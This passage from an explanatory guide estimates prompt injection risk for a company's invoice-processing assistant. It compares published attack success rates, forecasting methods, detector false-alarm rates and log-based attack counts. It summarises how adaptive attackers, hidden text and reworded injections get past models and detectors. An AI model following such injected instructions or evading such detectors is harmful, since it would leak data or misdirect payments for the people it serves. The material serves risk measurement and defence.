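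The second stage greatly lowered the measured attack success rate in some cases. Only 15.5% of one attack method's apparent successes against Opus 4.8 survived the panel, which reduced that method's success rate from about 49% to 7.7%. For another method against Fable 5.1, 93.8% survived, although a different model did the first round of scoring.

The judges disagreed a lot. GPT-6 Astra Pro considered 66.5% of the flagged responses harmful, but Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%. An earlier version of the study used three judges, one of which confirmed at least 99% of what it saw and so contributed almost nothing. Franco kept every judge's verdict, which makes it possible to see how the results depend on the number of votes required. These rates pool the two attack methods that all three models faced:

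| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 (main result) | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule, so its place in the ranking is fairly secure. Whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 is easier to break depends on the rule. The rate for Opus 4.8 varies more than sevenfold across the rules, far more than the sampling error with 15,652 attempts per model.

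The panel reviewed only responses that the first scorer had flagged, so it couldn't recover successes that the scorer had missed. Franco therefore calls the rates lower bounds, but that holds only if the panel's false alarms don't outnumber the missed successes. People checked only small samples of the confirmed cases. Hand-labelling a random sample of both flagged and unflagged responses would have made it possible to estimate both false alarms and missed successes.

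### Forecasting failures that are too rare to observe

A company assistant may read 200,000 documents a year, many more than anyone can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for using a much smaller test to estimate how dangerous the worst of a large number of inputs will be. Feng and colleagues' forecast instead covers further attempts at requests already in the test.

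The method starts by estimating, for each test input, the probability that it produces the harmful behaviour, since two inputs that both look safe in a single try can differ greatly in risk. The method converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest scores. It then plots each score against the logarithm of the share of inputs that score higher. The theory of extreme values suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line:

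ln(share of inputs with a higher score) = c × score + d

The method fits the constants c and d to the ten points and extends the line. To forecast the worst of N inputs, it finds the score that one in N inputs should exceed.

For example, suppose the team tests 1,000 malicious documents. According to the fitted line, one document in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of success, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. If p is the most dangerous document's chance of success, each tenfold increase in the number of documents multiplies −ln p by two-thirds. The forecast is therefore a 4.6% chance of success for the most dangerous document among 10,000, and 13% for the most dangerous among 100,000.

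Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the probability for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

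Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes little compute for someone who can read the model's internal probabilities. The accounts-payable team would instead have to run each document many times and count the leaks. In a smaller experiment that used repeated runs, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

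Besides accurate probabilities, the forecast requires that the line stay straight well beyond the tested inputs and that the test include the kinds of input that will prove most dangerous. Random sampling doesn't guarantee that the test will include them. If one document in 300 uses an especially effective trick, a test of 44 documents will probably contain none of them, while a year's worth of attacks might contain several.

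Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user messages marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast from 250 messages for another 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. Both groups came from a random split of the same messages, so the forecast failed without any change in users' behaviour. It also extrapolated much less far than a forecast from 1,000 documents to 100,000 would.

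Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures follow the line more closely. This greatly improved the forecasts in their experiments, but it is of little use to a company that can't retrain the model it rents.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead samples from a deliberately less safe version of the model, where harmful answers are common, and then weights the results to estimate how often the original would give them. According to a later post, *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, this needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. The method estimates the risk from a given input but can't show which inputs an attacker will think of.

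The extrapolation fails against an adaptive attacker because it assumes that future attacks are further random draws from the same collection. Under that assumption, a document as dangerous as the worst of 100,000 turns up about once in 100,000 tries. A fraudster who learns from each failure might write one on the twentieth try and then send it repeatedly, so the number of attacks no longer indicates how dangerous the worst one will be. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt, and say that real ones may.

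Franco's results show that tests with fixed disguises can understate the success rate of an attacker that adapts. Fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it into pieces, produced 17 confirmed successes against Fable 5 in 46,956 attempts. Even if each success involved a different request, the disguises would have worked on only 0.2% of the 7,826 requests. An attacker that revised its prompts in response to the model's replies succeeded on 5.0% of the same requests, usually within its first few steps. More tests with the fixed disguises would have made the estimate of their success rate more precise, but would not have revealed the adaptive attacker's higher rate.

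The accounts-payable team could use a forecast for fraudsters who copy attack texts from the internet and send them unchanged. If a fraudster revises the texts, the team has to run an adaptive attack and count how many tries it takes to succeed.

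## Reading the figures that developers and testing firms publish

The accounts-payable team could test its assistant because it had already built one. A company that is still choosing a model, or buying a finished product, often has only published figures to rely on. These come from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a new model before release, and from security companies' leaderboards. Figures for the same model can differ widely. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeed 0.2% of the time in one test and 10.0% in another.

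### Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed attack success rates. In February 2026, VentureBeat noted that the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 broke them down by type of use, number of attempts and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, does the same.

Its headline result comes from an indirect prompt injection benchmark that Gray Swan built with Anthropic, other developers, and British and American government testers. In 28 scenarios, competition participants looked for texts that would make an agent do something irreversible, such as sending out private data or moving money. The benchmark uses 1,130 of those texts, chosen because they worked on many models. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For Opus 4.8, released two months earlier,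 the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%.

The benchmark leaves out weak attacks, so the ones it includes are probably better than most fraudsters could write. But they are also general-purpose, so the benchmark may not cover attacks that work on only one model. Comparisons between developers are also slightly uneven. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards, but tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. That would favour the rivals, if anything. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was at a disadvantage because participants had developed attacks on it during the competition, and Anthropic warns that the model's result is not directly comparable.

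The card also covers agents that write code, operate a computer through its screen, or browse the web. These are the results with extended thinking, Anthropic's reasoning mode, and without added safeguards:

| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | Coding, per attempt | Computer use, per attempt | Browser, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
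| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

Of the four models, Sonnet 5 is the least robust on the Gray Swan benchmark but the most robust in the browser. Someone who used the Gray Swan column to choose a browser agent would prefer Mythos 5 to Sonnet 5, even though browser attacks succeeded about 32 times as often against Mythos 5.

The attackers also differ between columns. In the computer-use test, an automated attacker from Gray Swan practised directly on the test cases. In the coding test, it practised on earlier models and then applied what it had learned to the new ones, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better than 0.56%. Anthropic had previously offered outsiders rewards for attacking its latest model live, but it was still setting up that programme for Opus 5 when it published the card.

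Anthropic has since released several models. Its *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test, but adds that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Model names can confuse buyers. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity.

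### What the extra attempts reveal

Rates for one attempt and for several attempts are more informative together than separately. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the single-attempt rate would determine all the others through the formula for k attempts. Comparing that prediction with the published figure gives a rough idea of how unevenly a model's weaknesses are spread:

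| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5 (older test) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 (older test) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The gap for Opus 5 means little, since rounding could account for most of it. A true single-attempt rate of 0.15% would also round to 0.2%, and would predict 2.2%. The gaps for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and for Opus 4.5 over 100 attempts are much too large for rounding to explain.

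All three figures for Opus 4.5 fit a simple pattern in which each attempt works 7.5% of the time in 63% of the scenarios and never in the rest. This would give success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for 100. Other patterns could also fit, but any of them must include many scenarios where these attacks almost never work. A company can't tell from the average whether its own use falls in that group.

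The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which attributes them to a Gray Swan benchmark, but Gray Swan has built more than one. For several releases Anthropic reported results on the older Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which it retired with the Sonnet 5 card because Claude models were close to the best possible score. The Opus 4.5 figures probably come from that older test, so the drop from 4.7% to 0.2% doesn't measure Anthropic's progress. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, only 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, partly because the count included all the unskilled attempts.

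Successful attacks were most concentrated in the computer-use results for Opus 5. The attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario. If all 14 scenarios had been equally vulnerable, the same number of successes would have been spread across about nine of them. In the one vulnerable scenario, 7.5% of attempts worked, so an attacker who found it would need about 13 tries on average to succeed.

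With so few scenarios, the rates per scenario are imprecise. One success in 14 has a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 1% to 31%. The same problem may affect older figures that looked precise in the press. For Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported that computer-use attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11/14 and 8/14 after rounding. If that test also had 14 scenarios, the apparent benefit of the safeguards is a difference of only three scenarios.

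### Rates with and without safeguards

Anthropic uses two main protections against prompt injection in its own products. Probes check tool results for text that resembles an injected instruction before the model acts on them. Some products also offer "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. With auto mode on, an attack has to get past both the probes and the classifier.

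The browser test measured the effect of safeguards by making ten attempts in each of 129 simulated environments, using attacks from professional red-teamers. At least one attempt succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 environments without safeguards and in none with auto mode. The Decoder based the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* on the auto mode result.

The zero-success formula gives a 95% upper bound of about 2.3% for no successes in 129 environments, so as many as one similar environment in 43 could still be vulnerable. Anthropic also got zero successes with the model's thinking turned off, but that doesn't double the sample, because the environments were the same. The bound covers only attackers like those in the test, and the card doesn't mention any who practised against auto mode.

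Willison (2026) warned that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed where all 6,000 attempts had failed. He accepted that developers had made attacks much harder through model training, but still advised against deploying a system in which a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

A rate with safeguards can change while the model stays the same. VentureBeat, citing the May card, reported that safeguards cut the browser rate for Opus 4.8, with thinking on, from 31.5% to 0.5%. The July card gives the same 31.5% without safeguards but 0.08% with auto mode, or one success in 1,290 attempts. The rate with safeguards probably fell because auto mode, which Anthropic calls its strongest set of safeguards, protects better than the safeguards in the May test.

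Safeguards can also add little protection. In the coding test, probes reduced the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of vulnerable scenarios from 13 of 40 to four. Against Mythos 5, they reduced the rate only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of vulnerable scenarios rose from eight to 11. The probes are unlikely to have made the model more vulnerable, so the increase probably reflects variation between runs.

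The column a buyer should read depends on the product. Anthropic never runs Claude Cowork, its own office agent, without probes, so the unprotected browser rate overstates the danger to Cowork's users. A company that builds its own agent on the same model can't assume it will get the same protections, so it should start from the unprotected rate unless its supplier confirms in writing which safeguards are active.

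### What other developers disclose

OpenAI has published less detail, though its disclosure has improved. VentureBeat found that the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection in a single section, on known attacks against connectors (links to outside services). OpenAI reported the result as a robustness score, where higher is better, so readers had to convert it before comparing it with Anthropic's attack success rates.

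TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI added new results to its GPT-5.6 card in August. Direct attacks in chat, written by OpenAI's own automated attacker, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time, or about 75 times as often. The indirect rate is the relevant one for an assistant that reads invoices, though a salesperson could truthfully quote the direct rate instead.

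OpenAI's figures also conflict with Anthropic's on which version of GPT-5.6 is the most robust:

| Version | OpenAI's indirect test, average success rate | Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's card, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Sol is the weakest version in OpenAI's test and the strongest in Gray Swan's. The number of attempts can't explain this reversal. Attacks on Luna succeeded within 15 independent attempts 43.9% of the time, which requires an average single-attempt success rate of at least 3.8%, and more if Luna's weaknesses are concentrated. Sol's single-attempt rate on the same benchmark is lower, at 3.1%. The two tests must therefore differ in their attacks or their scenarios, and a buyer has no good way to tell which test is closer to the conditions in an accounts department.

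Both companies have a stake in the results they publish. OpenAI chose the tests of its own products, and Anthropic published a comparison that ranked its own model first. Anthropic's card also includes results the company might have preferred to omit, such as the 29.7% browser rate for Mythos 5, which makes its other results more credible.

Buyers can also check competitors' and testing firms' measurements of Google's and Meta's models. Anthropic's card puts Meta's Muse Spark at 16.5% within 15 attempts, the best result for any model from another developer. The newest Gemini models appear on two security companies' leaderboards.

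### Two leaderboards

Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026, with 17 benchmarks that include indirect prompt injection. The company says in its launch announcement (Gray Swan, 2026) that it pays for these public tests itself, controls what it publishes and has a policy on conflicts of interest. But it also sells private testing to AI developers, and red teaming and monitoring to businesses, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper on its 2026 competition. It therefore has reasons to stay on good terms with the companies it ranks. One result that counts against favouritism is that an Nvidia model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, had the worst prompt injection rate in iAfrica's account, at 94.3% within 15 attacks, even though Nvidia helped develop 12 of the tracker's benchmarks.

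The security company PromptArmor publishes a rival leaderboard based on its *FrontierBreach* benchmark. The benchmark takes professional tasks from an existing benchmark, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and adds attacks modelled on ones PromptArmor's researchers have found in real systems. The attackers' goals include stealing data and installing ransomware. PromptArmor advertises the attacks' high success rates against every developer's models as a strength of the benchmark. Alarming results are also good publicity for the company, because it sells help with AI vendor risk.

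Both companies have tested Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the tracker's rate for Kimi. The table adds two models for which Anthropic's card supplies a result on Gray Swan's benchmark, possibly in a different version from the tracker's:

| Model | Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts | FrontierBreach |
|---|---|---|
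| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% (Anthropic's card) | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% (Anthropic's card) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | 50.0% |

The sources broadly agree on which models are strong and which are weak. The two Gemini models rank in opposite order in the two sources, but the differences are tiny. In FrontierBreach, their rates of 2.4% and 4.3% are five and nine successful attacks out of 210. PromptArmor calls FrontierBreach the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan's tracker now lists some too.

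The result for Opus 5 is harder to dismiss. Gray Swan's attackers had 15 attempts, which should raise the success rate, yet FrontierBreach's rate is five times as high. FrontierBreach uses longer tasks and different attacks, and it runs every model at medium effort, which may mean less reasoning than in Anthropic's test. Familiarity may also contribute, because Anthropic helped build Gray Swan's benchmark and its researchers know that style of attack well, while PromptArmor's may have been new to them. The published results don't show how much each of these factors contributes.

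### Whether FrontierBreach's margins are wide enough

PromptArmor gives each rate a 95% margin of error, which is ±2.2 percentage points for Gemini 4 Carbon and ±7.1 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Every rate on the leaderboard is a multiple of 1/210, so each model apparently has 210 scored results. The leaderboard is also labeled "k=5", which could mean two things.

If PromptArmor ran 42 cases five times each, the 210 results are clustered, like the team's 20 attempts at each scenario. For a model with a 50% success rate, 210 independent results would give a margin of 6.8 points. If the five runs of each case always had the same outcome, the 210 results would amount to only 42 independent ones, and the margin would be 15.1 points. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same case, the margin would be 11.7 points. PromptArmor's published margin is 7.1 points, so it would include almost no allowance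 for the repeated runs.

If there were instead 210 separate cases, and an attack counted as successful when any of five attempts worked, the published margins would be about right. But each rate would then be the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, and a buyer who treated it as the chance that one malicious document succeeds would overstate the risk.

Under either reading, Grok 4.5, at 91.4%, is far more vulnerable to these attacks than Gemini 4 Carbon. The ten models in the middle of the table are harder to rank. They fall between 30.0% and 39.0%, and their published margins overlap heavily even without any correction. PromptArmor could separate them better by comparing results case by case, since all the models presumably faced the same tasks. Until then, a buyer has little reason to prefer the model in eighth place to the one in seventeenth.

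### What carries over to a company's own system

Published figures are most useful for drawing up a shortlist. The accounts-payable team could reasonably drop Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did badly on both leaderboards, unless it had a strong reason to keep it. Large changes within a single test are also informative. Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in all four of the card's settings, so a company running the older model has good reason to try the newer one.

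The shortlist has to name the exact model, because a developer's best-known figures usually belong to its expensive models and a department that processes 200,000 documents a year may choose a cheaper one. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. Most of its remaining weakness was in operating a computer through the screen, which the accounts-payable assistant doesn't do. Haiku is therefore a sensible candidate, but the team would still have to test it on invoices.

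The published rates themselves don't apply directly to another deployment. Suppose the assistant runs on Opus 5 and, as in the earlier example, faces ten attacks a year, with 40% of successful attacks uncontained and an average cost of $150,000. The expected yearly loss is $1,200 using Gray Swan's rate of 0.2%, $60,000 using FrontierBreach's 10.0%, and $6,000 using the 1.0% from the team's own test. Only the team's test measured attempts to email another supplier's account number.

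The model is also only one part of what the team tested. Published results don't cover the team's system prompt, its clerks' vague requests, the records its assistant can open or the suppliers who write back after a first reply. The card's browser results also don't show how often auto mode would block legitimate work, and an accounts department will soon switch off a safeguard that stops it from paying suppliers.

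A product with its own safeguards needs the same test, because the vendor may have measured its published rate on a different configuration. Before relying on that rate, the team should ask for the model version, the thinking setting, the active safeguards, the number of scenarios and attempts, and whether the attackers had practised on the protected product. If the vendor provides these details, the team can run its 20 attack texts on a trial copy with the same settings and check whether the product does as well with invoices.

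## Estimating prompt injection risk from production logs

Testing can measure how often attacks on the assistant succeed, but not how many real attacks arrive. The accounts-payable team has to estimate that number from the live assistant's logs. The logs are less informative than a manager might expect, mostly because detectors raise false alarms far more often than attacks are likely to occur.

### What the system can record

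| Record | What it can show about an attack | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's request and system prompt | What the assistant was meant to be doing | The text, which many systems don't save by default |
| Documents and search results | The planted instructions | The original file, including any hidden text |
| Tool calls | Which records the assistant opened and whom it emailed | Why it made the call |
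| Detector results | Which documents looked suspicious | The score, if the vendor supplies only a yes or no |
| Reports from clerks and suppliers | Harm that the software missed | Attacks that nobody noticed |

Tool calls are the most valuable of these. A suspicious invoice shows only that somebody may have tried an attack, but an email that sends one supplier's account number to another supplier is strong evidence that something went wrong. To trace that email to its cause, the team needs the same conversation ID on every record from that conversation, along with the text the assistant had just read.

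Many companies won't have the text of prompts, tool results and replies. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of a common standard for logging, requires software to record the type of operation and the model's provider, and recommends recording how much text went in and out. Saving the text itself is optional, and the standard warns that it is likely to contain personal data. A company that kept the defaults could see that the assistant had read a long document, but not that the document contained a request for a stranger's bank details.

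Commercial products record more about actions than about text. Microsoft says the audit log for its Copilot assistants records the type of access for each file or email that Copilot opens, whether the access succeeded, and whether an injection was detected. The log identifies each prompt and response but doesn't include the text, so a reviewer has to find the document separately. For AI applications from other companies, Microsoft charges by the record and keeps the logs for 180 days, so a team that wants a yearly figure would have to export them.

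The original file matters because attackers can hide text from human readers. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found that about 70% of the injections collected from the web were in parts of the page that browsers don't display. An invoice can contain hidden text too, so the team should save both the file and the text that the software extracted for the model.

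### What a detector's score means

Most injection detectors are small language models trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. The detector gives each document a score between 0 and 1, and the software flags the document if the score passes a threshold, often 0.5. A general-purpose model can do the same job. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, gave two such models a user's request and the output of a tool, and asked them whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. The score was the probability of the answer "Yes" relative to "No".

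A score of 0.99 looks like a 99% chance of an attack, but that could be true only if attacks were as common in the company's documents as in the data behind the score. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on a collection in which half the documents are attacks. A score of 0.99 then means odds of 99 to 1. If only one in 10,000 of the company's documents is malicious, the odds have to be adjusted:

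odds of an attack = odds implied by the score × (odds in the company's documents ÷ odds in the calibration data)

The result is 99 × (1/9,999) ÷ 1, or about 0.01, so a document with that score has roughly a 1% chance of being malicious.

Even a malicious document usually fails to compromise the assistant. In the team's own test, 1.0% of attacks succeeded. If that rate also holds for documents with high scores, a document with a score of 0.99 has about a one in 10,000 chance of compromising the assistant.

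Real detectors are also poorly calibrated to begin with. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained the same detector five times with different random seeds, each time choosing the threshold that worked best on a validation set. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, so a document that scored 0.5 would count as an attack at the lowest threshold and as harmless at the highest. The scores can still help reviewers decide which documents to read first.

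### How detectors perform on business text

Liu tested 15 detectors on 7,504 harmless passages from business emails, educational web pages and software documentation. The study also used two agent simulations, AgentDojo and τ-bench (customer service at a retailer and an airline). Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without any model, so every output was certain to be harmless, and then ran them again with planted attacks. The third benchmark was BIPIA, which contains attacks planted in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

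The table gives false positive rates at each detector's default threshold. The true positive rates use a stricter comparison, with each detector's threshold set so that it flags 1% of the harmless items in the same benchmark.

| Detector | False positives, ordinary text | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench | True positives, AgentDojo | True positives, τ-bench | True positives, BIPIA |
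|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

Formatting can greatly affect a detector's false positive rate. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of the business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs, which are structured records with labelled fields. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a record that only confirmed a password change. If the accounts-payable software turns each email into a record before the detector scans it, a trial on plain emails could greatly underestimate false alarms. Over 200,000 documents, a false positive rate of 1.2% means 2,400 false alarms, and 30.1% means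 about 60,000.

Of the three benchmarks, BIPIA is probably the most similar to invoices and supplier emails. PIGuard caught by far the most BIPIA attacks, but its developers had trained it on 1,116 BIPIA examples. The best of the other 14 detectors caught 57.2%. Liu chose each threshold using the same harmless items as the test, which favours the detectors, and used only fixed attacks. All of these true positive rates are therefore probably higher than a company would see against a determined attacker.

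A company should ask for both a detector's catch rate and its false-alarm rate. *PromptShield* (2025) tested an earlier PromptGuard detector at its default threshold and found that it caught only 22.8% of attacks, yet still wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless inputs. In the accounts-payable department, that would mean about 6,000 false alarms a year.

Harmless text that resembles an attack causes the most trouble. Shire and Kim found that a detector could score above 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of attacks caught, and still flag about a third of a set of harmless security-related texts. None of the three detectors they trained reached an F1 of 0.95 while flagging 10% or less of those texts, at any threshold. The set was deliberately difficult, so a third is not the rate to expect on invoices. But ordinary business writing can also cause false alarms. One simple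 detector flagged 25.2% of harmless legal text, and a supplier may well write "please ignore my previous invoice and pay this one instead".

### Two thousand alerts for 18 attacks

Suppose the accounts-payable team's detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless documents, which is better than most detectors that Liu tested. Suppose also that 20 of the year's 200,000 documents, or one in 10,000, are malicious.

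| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | about 2,000 | about 197,980 | 199,980 |
| Total | about 2,018 | about 197,982 | 200,000 |

The detector raises about 2,018 alerts a year, of which 18 are real, or one in 112. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 170 hours, which the company could probably afford to pay for. Keeping the reviewer attentive would be harder, because they would see a real attack about once every three weeks and dismiss more than a hundred false alarms in between.

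Catching more attacks would barely increase the share of alerts that are real. A detector with a true positive rate of 100% would raise 2,020 alerts for 20 real attacks. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would reduce the alerts to about 218, of which 18 would be real.

### Estimating the number of attacks from the alerts

A manager might want to skip the reading and work backwards from the number of alerts. The formula that corrects a test for judge errors does this in principle:

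number of attacks = (alerts − FPR × documents) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

With the exact rates, the estimate is the correct 20 attacks. But the team knows the false positive rate only approximately. If it assumes a rate of 0.9%, the estimate is (2,017.8 − 1,800) ÷ (0.9 − 0.009), or about 244 attacks. If it assumes 1.1%, the estimate is about −205.

The method fails because an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false positive rate changes the count by 200 documents, ten times the number of attacks. To keep the error from this rate within about 20 attacks, the team would have to label about 3.8 million harmless documents, or 19 years' worth. Even if the team knew the rate exactly, the 95% interval would still run from about −80 to 120 attacks, because the number of false alarms varies by chance from year to year.

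The false positive rate also changes as the documents change. If a large supplier adds a footer to its invoices with processing instructions for "automated systems", the detector may flag every invoice and produce several hundred false alerts.

Reading the alerts gives a much better estimate. If reviewers correctly identify the 18 real attacks, the team can divide 18 by the detector's true positive rate of 90% to estimate that there were 20 attacks in total. The false positive rate then affects only the reviewers' workload. Allowing for chance variation in the number of real attacks found, the underlying yearly rate has a range of about 12 to 32. The main weakness is now the 90% figure, which came from test attacks. If the detector catches only 45% of real fraudsters' attacks, the 18 it caught imply a total of 40.

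### Attacks that nobody confirms

The true positive rate is hard to check in live use because reviewers normally read only the flagged documents and don't see the attacks the detector missed. The review queue can look the same whether the detector misses half of all attacks or none.

Randomly sampling the unflagged documents is unlikely to reveal missed attacks when they are rare. In the example, two of the 197,982 unflagged documents are attacks, so a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of containing either. If the sample contains no attacks, the rule of three still gives a 95% upper bound of nearly 600 missed attacks. Reviewers are more likely to find missed attacks by reading the documents that scored just below the threshold, though this won't find attacks that scored far below it.

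A second detector can help estimate roughly how many attacks the first one missed. Suppose reviewers confirm 18 attacks from the first detector's alerts and 15 from the second's, with 12 on both lists. The first detector therefore caught 12 of the 15 attacks that the second found. If it catches the same share of all attacks, there were about 22 or 23 in total (18 × 15 ÷ 12). This estimate assumes that the two detectors miss attacks independently, but they often miss the same ones. In Liu's tests, injections that asked for an unrelated, harmless task got past nearly every detector.

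Clerks can't fill the gap, because a successful attack may leave no visible sign, as the concealed attacks in the public competitions showed. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test in which the security company Forcepoint used hidden text in an email to take control of an assistant that writes summaries. The test shows that the person reading the summary may have nothing to report, but not how often this would happen in a defended system, because the assistant had no added protection.

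Attackers also change their methods once they learn what a detector catches. Suppose the number of attacks doubles from 20 to 40, but half of them use new wording that the detector catches only 10% of the time. Confirmed attacks would rise only from 18 to 20. If all 40 used the new wording, confirmed attacks would fall to four, and a manager looking at the dashboard could easily conclude that the problem was going away. Ma and colleagues' rewritten attacks on PIGuard suggest that such wording isn't very difficult to find.

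*CorrectGuard*, by Microsoft researchers Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), describes systems in which privacy rules or contracts prevent staff from inspecting what users send. The operator knows what the detector decided but can't check whether it was right. The researchers used labelled data from elsewhere to train other models to predict whether a detector's decision was correct. They tested each predictor on a dataset it had not seen, repeating this across 13 datasets. For one weak detector, whose decisions were right 58% of the time, the best predictor correctly judged whether the decision was right in 84% of cases.

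The same kind of predictor helped another detector on only six to eight of the 13 datasets. It helped much less, if at all, when it was given only a scrambled fingerprint of the text. The datasets also contained far more attacks than a real inbox would. A predictor that was wrong in 16% of the accounts-payable department's cases would make about 32,000 mistakes a year while being used to find errors that involve 20 attacks. Faulkner and colleagues found the scores useful for ranking decisions by reliability, so the accounts-payable team could use them to decide what to review first, but not to count attacks.

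### Injections on the public web

Since its own logs can't easily supply an attack rate, the team might look for one in studies of the public web.

Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly snapshots each contain 2 to 3 billion web pages. Software looked for typical phrases, such as instructions addressed to an AI, then Google's Gemini model classified the intent, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection itself. Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found the 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026 that the SC Media article cited, but Google's post gives no counts. The attempts were mostly crude, and many looked like pranks or experiments.

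Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion pages from the October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 telltale phrases and checked all 27,860 matches. Only 12,075 were real injections, on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Site operators had placed 81% of the injections, and only 2% came from visitors' comments and posts. Many of the operators seemed to want to protect their content or identify AI bots rather than steal from anyone. When the researchers tested a selection of the injections on 13 models, the models followed them in at most 8% of trials, and in about 1% or fewer when the page kept its original structure.

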